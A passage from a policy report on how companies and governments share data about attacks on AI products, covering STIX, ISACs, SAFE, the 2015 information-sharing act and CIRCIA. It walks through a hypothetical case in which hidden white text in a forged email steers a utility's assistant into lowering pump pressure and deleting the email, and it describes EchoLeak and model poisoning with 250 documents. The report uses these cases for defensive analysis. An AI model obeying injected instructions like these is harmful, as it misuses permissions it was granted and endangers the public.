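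| Part of the record | What the utility shares | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Outside email that the assistant read automatically | Staff names and addresses |
| Cover story | Request about a seal replacement | Contractor's name and work-order number |
| Concealment | White text on a white background | Nothing |
| Break from the task | False statement that the summary is finished | Nothing |
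| Authority used | Permission the assistant already had | Account name and network details |
| Aims, in order | Lower the pressure, then delete the email | Pump number, setting and site |
| Route back to the attacker | None | Nothing |
| Defence that failed | Standing instruction to ignore suspicious requests | Nothing |
| What exposed the attack | Pressure sensor independent of the assistant | Sensor's location |
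| Product | Versions of the assistant and model, and success rate in repeat tests | The utility's own settings |

The row on authority separates two kinds of attack that need different fixes. McHugh distinguishes persuading a model to do something it would normally refuse from directing how it uses permissions it already has. The forged email does the second, so reducing the model's permissions would help more than better refusal training. The route back is empty because the attacker did not need any data, so a utility that watches only for data leaving its network would have missed this attack.

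It is harder to decide whether to share the sender's address. If the attacker registered the address, other utilities can block it, but if the attacker took over a real contractor's mailbox, publishing the address exposes another victim.

The utility then adds a label from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. ATLAS classifies an injection that arrives through outside content as "indirect". If every company uses the same label, an analyst can count similar attacks without reading every report.

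#### Who receives it

The utility also has to tell recipients how widely they may share the record. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this. Red information is for the named recipients only. Amber information can go to people who need it within the recipient's organisation and among its clients, and a stricter version of amber excludes the clients. Green information can circulate within a community, such as the water sector, and clear information can go to anyone. The labels are a convention and not a law, so they rely mainly on trust.

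| Recipient | What it gets | Label | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | The record, the hidden text and the relevant log entries | Amber, strict | Takes away the assistant's control of pumps and updates every customer's copy |
| Developer | The hidden text, model version and success rate, without the utility's name | Amber, strict | Tests and trains its models on reworded versions |
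| Other water utilities | The record without the hidden text | Amber | Cut the assistant's access to pumps until the update arrives |
| Public | The weakness and its repair, once customers have the update | Clear | Other integrators check their own products |

The integrator's change is the most valuable because it protects every customer against any wording of this attack. The developer's change reaches more products but only makes the attack less likely to work. The other utilities can act the same day, since they don't need the hidden text to check whether their own assistant can change a pump.

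#### How computers exchange it

A body that handles thousands of reports needs this information in a format that software can read, usually STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), a common language for describing threats and the steps that reduce them. A companion standard, TAXII, sets the rules for sending STIX records securely between organisations.

STIX was designed before language models came into wide use, and its standard fields don't fit the pump record well. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes extra fields for prompt injection and model poisoning, and McHugh lists a STIX extension as future work. Until companies agree on an extension, much of the record has to go into free text or custom fields. Free text is harder for software to search, and it is where an attacker would hide an injection aimed at the recipient.

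Even ordinary attack data takes a lot of work to prepare for sharing. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) reports how 18 practitioners do it. Most use simple scripts and human analysis, and only three use language models. Seventeen named the exposure of sensitive information as a problem, 13 had trouble picking out the malicious parts from noisy data, and ten struggled to match what they saw to a standard catalogue. A water utility with one IT manager is unlikely to do this well. It would be more realistic for the integrator to build an export button into the product, preset to remove sensitive information.

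### Matching attacks without sharing the text

Companies may be able to compare attacks without revealing the prompts at all. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a method they developed at Microsoft, which runs several AI services that privacy rules keep apart. When one service flags a suspicious prompt, it creates a fingerprint in four steps:

1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
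2. A model converts the remaining text into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so reworded versions get similar lists.
3. Each positive number becomes a 1 and every other number a 0.
4. The software flips some of these bits at random.

In the last step, each bit keeps its value with probability:

p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

The company chooses α, which sets the chance that each bit of the fingerprint stays the same. At α = 0 every bit is random, so the fingerprint reveals nothing and can't be used to find matches. At α = 2 each bit has an 88% chance of staying the same. If two services separately fingerprint the same text at this setting, about 79% of their bits should agree (0.88² + 0.12²), compared with roughly half for unrelated texts. The other services can search their old logs for close matches and watch for new ones without the first service sharing a readable prompt.

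Gill and colleagues report that BinaryShield had an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means finding every related attack with no false alarms. An older privacy-preserving method scored 0.77. In a more realistic large-scale test, BinaryShield matched attacks correctly 79.2% of the time, about 93% of the rate for the same approach without the privacy steps.

These tests covered the separate services of one company. Competing companies would all have to use the same model in step 2 for their fingerprints to be comparable. Privacy is also limited because the method is designed to reveal matches. A recipient can fingerprint a guess, such as a sentence naming a particular hospital, and see whether it matches. Another utility can learn from a match that someone has tried a similar attack, but the integrator can't tell from it which permission to remove, so fingerprints could supplement the pump record but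 not replace it.

### Sector information-sharing centres

Operators usually exchange threat information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), which serves the companies of one sector. WaterISAC, for example, serves American water utilities, and Health-ISAC serves hospitals and other health organisations. When a member reports an attack, the centre's staff can remove the member's name, compare the report with others and warn the other members. WaterISAC would be the natural way to share the pump record with other utilities.

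IT-ISAC, the technology companies' centre, says in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that it often shares AI-related threat intelligence and has dedicated forums for it, and that other sectors' centres also monitor the subject. But the post describes AI as one of many tools that attackers use, alongside phishing and customised malware, and gives no example of a record about an attack on a language model. So the post shows that channels for sharing exist, but not that companies use them to exchange data about such attacks.

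City water departments can also turn to the Multi-State ISAC, which serves state and local governments. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), the pilot will give participants OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which risks to reduce first. This help is welcome because many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff. But the pilot's stated aims do not include sharing records of attacks on AI products.

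How freely members share information in these centres depends partly on legal protection. Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reports that infrastructure operators' associations want Congress to renew the main American law on cybersecurity information-sharing for ten years.

### Exchanges among AI companies

The largest developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in the most advanced models. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many concern prompt injection or whether any has led a developer to change a model.

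Developers could use the agreement to quickly share the injected text from the pump record. The agreement would do less to address the weakness that mattered most, because the integrator and the utility are not members. Some members also build products for businesses, but a small company that sells pump assistants would have to rely on its model's developer to pass on a warning.

The Coalition for Secure AI has a broader membership, including developers, cloud companies and security vendors. It started in July 2024 under OASIS Open, the standards body that also maintains STIX and TAXII. Its members work together on guidance and tools for securing AI systems, so they mostly exchange methods. That makes it a plausible place to agree on the missing STIX fields, but it is not set up to warn a utility about an attack on the day it happens.

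#### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal closest to the pump record. Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched with cloud, software and security companies on 27 July 2026, announced plans for it on 4 August. Muncaster reports that the group behind SAFE has more than 120 organisations.

Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify any organisation affected. Reviewers would examine the whole system, including the model, tools, monitoring, people and suppliers, to find lessons rather than assign blame. SAFE might then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings that anyone could reuse.

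For the pump assistant, a reusable test might be a set of forged maintenance emails that every integrator could use before a release. A recommended setting might block any model that reads outside email from logging in to plant equipment. Both would help companies that never see the original record, without revealing which utility was attacked.

SAFE was still a draft open for comment in August, and no exchange of records under it has been reported. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) explains that Nvidia and others formed the alliance behind SAFE in response to Anthropic's opposition to open models. A developer of closed models may hesitate to share records of its failures with a group that argues for open ones. The draft partly addresses this concern, since it would treat open and proprietary systems equally and let no single vendor control the findings.

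Specialists want exchanges of this kind. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. They ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors sell AI security testing or tools for monitoring agents, but they have less to gain from better sharing than from several other items on the list. The rankings are expert opinion and do not measure how many attacks sharing would prevent.

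### Whether the US government's AI-ISAC exists

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, so it could connect an AI developer with a water utility more easily than a sector centre can.

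There is no public sign that the AI information-sharing centre exists. Cybersecurity Dive reported that on 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said there was no timeline and that a draft memo was still moving between agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes an "ongoing policy dialogue" between government and industry. The Wilson Center's review of the plan, which runs to 27 August 2026, does not mention the centre and found that progress on 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations could not be publicly verified. Preparations may have continued privately, but an ISAC has to recruit members, so it could hardly have operated for long without anyone noticing.

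Andersen said in February that the government wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE.

IT-ISAC thinks a new centre is unnecessary because the government can already send what it knows to the existing ones. IT-ISAC is one of those centres, so it has an interest in this position, but its argument is strong for attacks made with AI, which hit each sector's ordinary computers. The argument is weaker for attacks on models. The pump record has to reach a developer and an integrator whose other customers may be banks and hospitals, and a warning shared only within the water sector would not reach them.

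Proposals also differ on who should belong. Banerjee and Aarne want an AI-ISAC in which the developers of the most advanced models exchange intelligence with national security agencies. That would suit their main concern, a foreign state secretly tampering with a model, but it would leave out the integrators, who can repair the pump assistant.

For now, the nearest federal channel is voluntary. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for the companies and agencies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. It explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply and what CISA does with the reports. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that a federal AI task force announced in October 2026 is also meant to work with infrastructure operators and AI companies.

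### Software flaws that AI models find

Two better-known American efforts of 2026 share reports of software security flaws rather than attack data. Advanced models can now search ordinary software for such flaws at great speed. Each report names a product, a version and a fault in the code, which no attacker may ever have used. Attack data describes what an attacker did or tried to do, which may not have involved faulty code.

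Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of critical infrastructure companies early access to its Claude Mythos model, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The companies have reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used software, so that the software's makers could fix them before the details became public.

The White House (2026) launched the government's version, Gold Eagle, in July under an executive order of 2 June. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services will use it to share the vulnerabilities they discover and avoid duplicating work. According to the law firm Steptoe, Gold Eagle was planned to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and set priorities for repairs and the distribution of patches. Faegre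 Drinker (2026), another law firm, says a CISA fact sheet of 14 August narrowed that role to sorting reports and removing duplicates before they enter an existing platform.

Both efforts can protect the parts around a language model. If Mythos found a fault in the connector that a pump assistant uses to search manuals, the connector's maker could patch it and every utility could install the patch. The two efforts offer much less protection against the forged email. Krell told Muncaster that when a model uses access it should not have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish".

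Some injections exploit a fault that the maker can repair. In the 2025 attack known as EchoLeak, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data. The attackers' instructions appeared under many different headings to make Copilot likely to retrieve the email whatever the user asked about. The data then left through an image link that passed through one of Microsoft's servers. EchoLeak received an ordinary vulnerability number, CVE-2025-32711. Security researchers discovered it, so the report was also a test finding.

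Gold Eagle could in principle handle the part of an attack record that concerns a product fault like that one. In the pump record, that part would be the assistant's permission to change pumps, if the integrator and the government agreed to treat an excessive permission as a vulnerability. The hidden text, the log and the near misses would still have to be shared another way. Gold Eagle may contribute most to attack data by bringing AI developers and essential services into one arrangement that could later take other kinds of report.

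## Why companies withhold attack data and what might change that

Most of the exchanges that could carry the pump record depend on companies choosing to send it. The argument that they will send too little has three premises:

1. A record of an attack mostly helps other companies, because its owner already knows what happened.
2. The owner bears most of the cost of sharing it.
3. The owner can usually read other companies' records whether or not it shares its own.

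If all three are true, each company will wait for the others, and all of them will know less than they could.

### What sharing costs the company that does it

The water utility's record of the attack is embarrassing, and the shared maintenance account behind the attack could lead to a regulatory investigation or a lawsuit. The integrator may worry that a competitor will show the record to the integrator's customers. Someone also has to remove personal details from the log before sharing it. If the record leaks before the integrator repairs the product, other attackers will learn what text to use against it.

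The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) lists similar fears from before 2015, when US companies that reported a weakness risked exposing business secrets, facing questions under competition law, or being sued by shareholders. Shared information has also leaked. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a hacker who intercepted documents from CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list. In January 2003 another company cut ties with CERT, claiming that the centre had passed the company's vulnerability reports to outsiders.

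These costs can stop an exchange that would benefit everyone. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 water utilities each have one attack record a year. Sharing a record costs its owner $50,000 in staff time, legal advice and risk, and saves each of the other 19 utilities $10,000. If everyone shares, each utility gains a net $140,000. But a utility that withholds its own record and reads everyone else's gains $190,000, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will withhold it.

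### What two economic models predict

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to two companies that share what they learn. In this model, sharing leads each company to spend less on its own security. The level of security can still rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily one company's spending can replace the other's.

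The utility from the earlier example, which spends $1.24 million and has a 22% chance of a breach when it acts alone, illustrates two of these outcomes. Suppose half of what a similar neighbour spends also protects this utility, and vice versa. Each can then cut its spending to $0.82 million and keep the same 22% risk. If the neighbour's information instead makes every dollar the utility spends twice as productive, the utility spends $1.08 million and its risk falls to 16%.

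| | Utility spends | Breach probability | Expected loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $1.24 million | 22% | $20.1 million |
| Neighbour's spending replaces its own | $0.82 million | 22% | $20.1 million |
| Neighbour's information makes its spending more productive | $1.08 million | 16% | $14.2 million |

Sharing saves money in both cases, but it helps the public only in the second. Attack data could fit either case. A list of poisoned web pages mostly saves the next developer the work of finding them, while an integrator can use the pump record to decide which permission to remove first.

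Gordon and colleagues also found that these gains are unlikely without a further incentive. Each company does best by breaking the agreement, sharing less and relying on what the other provides, so both underinvest.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set prices. Sharing makes security products more effective and reassures customers, which increases demand and eases price competition. When one company shares or invests more, the other does more of both. The effect is stronger for larger companies and in more competitive industries. Companies also share more when one joins an exchange and commits to a level of sharing before the other joins.

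The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gordon and colleagues count only the savings from shared information, while Gal-Or and Ghose also count sales. A water utility has no competitors, so Gordon and colleagues' model fits it better. Integrators and developers do compete, and Gal-Or and Ghose's model might describe them if buyers could tell which products had improved, but buyers often can't, as with the two pump assistants. Even in Gal-Or and Ghose's more hopeful model, companies would need extra incentives to share as much as would be best for society.

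### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress tried to make sharing less risky with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows companies to share this information with each other and with the federal government despite any other law. Competitors may exchange it without violating competition law. State and local public-records laws do not apply to it, and state regulators may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules but not to punish a company's lawful activity.

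The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) also requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over the sharing itself if the company followed the act's rules. One rule requires companies to first remove personal information they know is not directly related to the threat. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), recent inspector general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the act.

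#### Its lapses and extensions

The act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. It then lapsed for a few days until 3 February, when President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill later moved the end date to 11 December, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

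Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that lawmakers released another stopgap on 8 December, three days before the deadline. The stopgap would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the act again.

A longer renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties and the Trump administration. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill includes one. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked long extensions that do not also bar the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*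 (2026) describes two bills from Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, that would extend the act through fiscal year 2035. A House committee unanimously approved a similar bill with some changes.

The obstacle may soon disappear. Matishak expects Democrat Maggie Hassan to lead the committee when her party takes control of the Senate in January, and Hassan co-sponsored one of the ten-year bills.

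#### What happened when it lapsed

The lapses offer a rough test of how much the act matters. Errol Weiss, security chief of the hospitals' exchange, Health-ISAC, said the 2025 lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, according to Paubox, a vendor of secure email for health care. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change". The act's supporters had predicted serious damage before the lapses, and the Congressional Research Service still warned in May 2026 that private exchange "may collapse" without the act.

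Both men run exchanges and support renewal, so they had good reason to report any damage they saw. However, the lapses were short, and members could expect Congress to renew the law. Daniel also thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that had not yet started sharing or wanted to share more. That would hinder the sharing of data about attacks on language models more than data about ordinary threats, because most integrators and operators would be sharing it for the first time.

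### Whether the act covers attacks on language models

The act was written years before companies put language models into products and does not mention AI. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) states that AI-related information is protected only if it qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way to defeat a security control, or the harm from an incident. A security control is a safeguard for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. The definition of a threat excludes constitutionally protected speech and actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service.

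Applied to typical records, these definitions give mixed results:

| Record | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forged email that makes the assistant change a pump | Yes | It defeats a safeguard and alters a system without permission |
| Jailbreak that makes a hospital assistant reveal another patient's notes | Yes | It breaches the confidentiality of stored information |
| Jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon | Doubtful | The chatbot's refusal protects outsiders, not the system or its data |
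| Drug dose that an intruder changed in a hospital's library | Yes | It damages the integrity of stored information |
| Malicious text on a public website that a developer later trains on | Uncertain | The attacker never entered the developer's systems and may claim free speech |
| Model's tendency to obey hidden text, before any attack | Probably | It is a feature of software that could help someone defeat a safeguard |
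| Model's tendency to invent drug doses | No | It defeats no safeguard |

The act therefore covers the attacks that matter most to a water utility. The U.S. Code names industrial control systems, although the Congressional Research Service says the definitions do not explicitly cover operational technology.

Developers have more reason to worry, because the legal uncertainty concerns poisoned public text. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A developer would struggle to find 250 such pages among billions without a list from another developer, but a cautious lawyer could advise against sharing that list.

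CISA's playbook for sharing AI incidents further complicates reporting because it excludes "AI safety topics", which it says include risks to human life, health and property. In a waterworks, a security failure is also a risk to health. The utility could report the forged email under the playbook, but would have to use other procedures to report an assistant that recommended an unsafe chlorine dose with no attacker involved.

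Daniel told Roll Call that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He said Congress should still add terms for attacks such as distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. CNAS also wants Congress to use the renewal to update the act for AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests either naming new kinds of attack or making the language more general. A general phrase, such as "a method of making an AI system act against the instructions of its developer or operator", would settle most of the doubtful cases above and would need updating less often than a list. It would also lead companies to share more private conversations, so the duty to remove personal information would matter more.

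### Competition law

Competition authorities worry that competitors who meet to exchange information will fix prices or divide up customers. The 2015 act's exemption lets two integrators exchange the pump record or help each other investigate it. But the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* says the act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

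The limits are sensible, but some useful conversations come close to them. Suppose three integrators learn that a developer's model follows instructions in hidden text unusually often. They can share the test results, but agreeing to stop buying the model until the developer fixes it may be a boycott. If they agree to delay their next products until they have removed a dangerous permission, they are discussing future competition. Neither agreement is necessarily illegal, but the act would not protect either one.

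The exemption also depends on the definition of an indicator. If a weapons jailbreak falls outside that definition, two developers who share information about it are subject to ordinary competition law, without the exemption's protection. Updating the definitions would also clarify competition law, without allowing competitors to make new kinds of deals. An exchange can reduce the remaining risk by discussing only technical records and letting each company decide independently what to buy and when to release.

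### Whether sharing programmes work

The largest public test is CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that lets the computers of government and private participants exchange indicators. A 2024 audit by the Homeland Security inspector general found that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% (as reported by The Record).

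The two declines have different explanations. Indicators fell mostly because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns, so the 93% drop is weak evidence of whether private companies were willing to share. It does show how fragile an exchange is when most of its data comes from one source. The loss of more than half the participants is more worrying. The inspector general attributed it partly to CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep contributors, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

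In 2019 and 2020, CISA added participants and reported sharing more indicators, but the inspector general's previous review found limited progress on the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022). In September 2025, days before the act first expired, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that CISA had met the act's requirements but had no final plan for the service's future. A joint review by several inspectors general was more favorable, judging sharing under the act adequate although barriers remained, as Mondaq reported.

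Neither counts of participants and indicators nor a simple comparison of members with other companies can show whether joining an exchange reduces attacks. Companies that join probably have larger security teams, which would make membership look useful even if it did nothing, but those teams also detect more breaches, which would make it look harmful. A better test would admit applicants to a new exchange in random order and compare how quickly the early and late groups removed a dangerous permission after a warning. An exchange for AI incidents could do this cheaply while it was still growing.

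### Four remedies

Each of the main remedies changes a different part of the 20 utilities' calculation.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Cuts the $50,000 cost of sharing, perhaps to $20,000 | Keeping the record still pays better |
| Anonymised pooling | Removes much of the damage to reputation | Others may guess who was attacked |
| Membership tied to contribution | A utility that shares nothing loses records worth $190,000 | Shuts out those with nothing to give |
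| Compulsory reporting | Adds a legal penalty for silence | Reports may be late and thin |

#### Legal protection

The 2015 act already protects most records about attacks on operators. Renewing it permanently with updated definitions would cost little and would help most where companies want to share but their lawyers object. But it would not lead companies to share if they expect nothing in return. Sharing changed little when the protection lapsed, probably because members who already shared had other reasons to do so.

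#### Anonymised pooling

Sector centres already remove members' names, and CISA says it anonymises the data it receives before using it. This works well in a large group. But if only three utilities use a certain pump assistant, a report that names the product narrows the victim to one of those three. Removing the product's name would protect the victim but make the report useless to the other two.

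Pooling attack data through the integrator avoids part of this problem. If its contracts allow it, an integrator with 200 customers could collect rejected forms and blocked emails from all of them and send out one repair without saying where the attack happened. Customers would not have to volunteer records of embarrassing incidents. But the integrator would control the evidence of its own product's failures, so some outside body should also receive it.

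#### Membership tied to contribution

An exchange can refuse to serve companies that never contribute. In the example, a utility that withheld its record would save $50,000 but lose access to other utilities' records worth $190,000, so it would share. But in an exchange with only six members, each would receive five records worth $50,000 in total, which only matches the cost of contributing. With fewer members, joining loses money. *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs*, a simulation study, likewise found that free-riding may make sharing more volatile and less beneficial early on. A new exchange may need a few large developers to contribute first, or public money until it has enough members.

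Companies that hide attacks are also hard to distinguish from companies that have not noticed any. A city water department with poor logs might have nothing to contribute, even though it needs the warnings most. If the exchange sets a quota instead, companies can fill it with worthless indicators. A fairer rule would require developers and integrators to contribute test results and near misses, and let small operators receive warnings for free.

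The US government could not run such a scheme under the 2015 act, which gives federal agencies no power to withhold indicators from companies that do not contribute, or to make a grant or contract depend on contributing. A private exchange can set its own terms. To reward sharing through federal purchasing, Congress would need to change this provision or rely on another law.

#### Compulsory reporting under CIRCIA

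The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Reporting under the law remains voluntary until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed Congress's deadline and then aimed for September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). It has since sent the rule to the White House budget office (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), where it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

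The delay in the CIRCIA rule is partly due to its overlap with existing reporting requirements. Patrick Miller of the consultancy Ampyx Cyber notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing duties, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A single form that all the agencies accept would help a utility with one IT manager more than a longer deadline would.

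CIRCIA would also miss much of the attack data that matters for language models. Nobody lost water because of the forged email, so the utility might reasonably decide the incident was not substantial. The rejected forms in the better assistant's log would be even less likely to qualify. CIRCIA and the 2015 act complement each other. The Congressional Research Service describes CIRCIA as occasional, one-way reporting of past events, whereas the 2015 act supports continual exchange in all directions.

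The service also raises the option of requiring companies that collect threat data from many customers, such as security firms and cloud providers, to share it. The requirement would suit integrators and developers too, because one report from an integrator could replace dozens from its customers, and the integrator would understand the product.

### Whether compulsory reports would be late and thin

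Critics of compulsory reporting expect companies to file at the last permitted hour and say as little as they can. Economic incentives support this expectation, because a company that must share still gains by sharing less. Under a 72-hour rule, lawyers may write the report before engineers know what happened. Logs as poor as the weak pump assistant's would make this more likely.

Even a report with only the date, the product and the effect would help show how often prompt injection succeeds in essential services, provided that most victims filed one. Voluntary reports cannot show this, because nobody knows how many attacks go unreported.

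How much detail companies report depends largely on what the form covers. CISA's voluntary checklist already covers the model's version, the outside systems it could reach directly, and the hostile prompt and the model's response. A compulsory form could require the first two within 72 hours and the prompt after the investigation, much as the EU's rules require an early warning followed by a fuller report. In November, CISA also added questions about attackers' techniques to its incident form.

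A company can fill in even a good reporting form without investigating thoroughly or explaining what it would have done differently. Engineers are more likely to discuss what they would change in a confidential exchange, so compulsory reports should add to voluntary sharing instead of replacing it. CISA would also have to turn reports into warnings within days, so that other utilities using the same assistant could disconnect it from their pumps.

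### Whether immunity hides negligence

People who want careless companies held liable for the harm they cause worry about legal protection for sharing attack data. They ask whether the water utility could escape responsibility for the shared maintenance account by disclosing its record.

A company mostly can't escape liability for an attack by sharing data about it under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act blocks lawsuits over the sharing of a record, but not lawsuits over the attack it describes. A resident who fell ill after an attack could still sue the utility or the integrator, though such claims already face difficulties. The act also preserves any other duty to give information to the federal government, so a company could not avoid a CIRCIA report by first sharing the same facts with its sector's exchange.

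The objection is stronger in the case of regulators. A state water regulator that receives the record is not allowed to use it to penalise the utility, even if the record plainly shows bad practice. The regulator would have to find the shared account through its own inspection. This is a real drawback, but without the protection the regulator would probably not have received the record at all. The drawback is smallest where inspectors regularly check permissions, because they would find the account anyway.

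The act also doesn't require companies to act on the warnings they receive, so a utility could read the pump record and leave its own assistant connected without violating the act. A victim could still argue under ordinary negligence law that the utility knew of the danger. Congress could also require operators to record what they did about each serious warning, so that auditors could check.

The criticism would be fair if the immunity were broader. The safe harbour that Clinton proposes on behalf of the Internet Security Alliance would limit liability for the attack itself, and a company should have to meet a demanding baseline to earn that protection. Sharing a record of an attack should not be enough, because a careless company can do that as well as a careful one.

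## Objections to government action on pace, competition, capture and capacity

Rewards, binding rules, liability law and compulsory reporting all need a government that can choose sensible terms and keep them up to date. Critics doubt that it can, arguing that government is too slow, that its rules would hold American companies back, that large developers would shape the rules to suit themselves, and that agencies don't have enough staff. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a wave of proposals for new AI rules from lawmakers in both parties, prompted by incidents that included the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.

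### Whether government is too slow

In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Tews (2026) argues that industry should lead because cyber threats change within hours. The main example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. At first, companies with early access to the Mythos model had to keep their findings confidential, which they had requested because they feared that publication would guide attackers. By May, Anthropic had decided that secrecy was the greater risk, and it let partners share flaws, tools and fixes with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. Tews argues that a federal agency running the same programme would have moved too slowly.

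The record supports much of this criticism. The EU postponed its high-risk AI requirements by 16 months because the standards were not ready, and the 2022 US incident-reporting law still has no final rule. Industry, by contrast, started some work early. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that the forum has set up a channel for sharing threat information and put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations.

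But private bodies fall behind too. Fortune (2026) reported in April, from a meeting of standards-setters near Washington, that their rules were "struggling to keep up", and most of the organisations it listed are not government agencies. Glasswing is also a favourable example, because Anthropic was correcting its own policy and needed nobody's permission. Companies have been much slower where other people bear the loss, as the old and avoidable flaws in CISA's catalogue show.

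Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2026, think the speed of AI is a reason to act sooner. As operators build AI into their core work, it replaces some of the people who could have stepped in or gone back to the old method. Repairs then become difficult and "prohibitively costly". They add that the current investment boom can pay for making systems resilient, but only for a limited time.

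This argument depends on how likely an early rule is to be wrong and how much more a later fix would cost. Suppose the integrator of the pump assistant can separate incoming email from the model's tools for $200,000 before release. If it waits until 200 utilities have connected the product, each utility must also spend $50,000 to change and retest its installation, which brings the total to $10.2 million. Requiring the separation before release saves $10 million if it is the right fix. If it is the wrong one, the $200,000 is wasted and the right fix still costs $10.2 million later. Acting now is cheaper on average unless the chance of choosing the wrong fix is above 98%.

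That threshold is high because the wrong rule does little damage in this example. If the rule also cost each utility $30,000 in lost usefulness, as a badly chosen filter might, the threshold would fall to about 62%. The case for acting early is therefore strong for cheap measures that are likely to stay useful, and much weaker for a particular product or technique.

Tews accepts part of this and wants government to set "minimum floors to prevent the worst outcomes" and to fill gaps that industry cannot or will not address. The remaining dispute is over whether standards should follow practice, as Tews wants. Some of the most useful measures, however, have already been in practice for decades.

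### Starting from established practice

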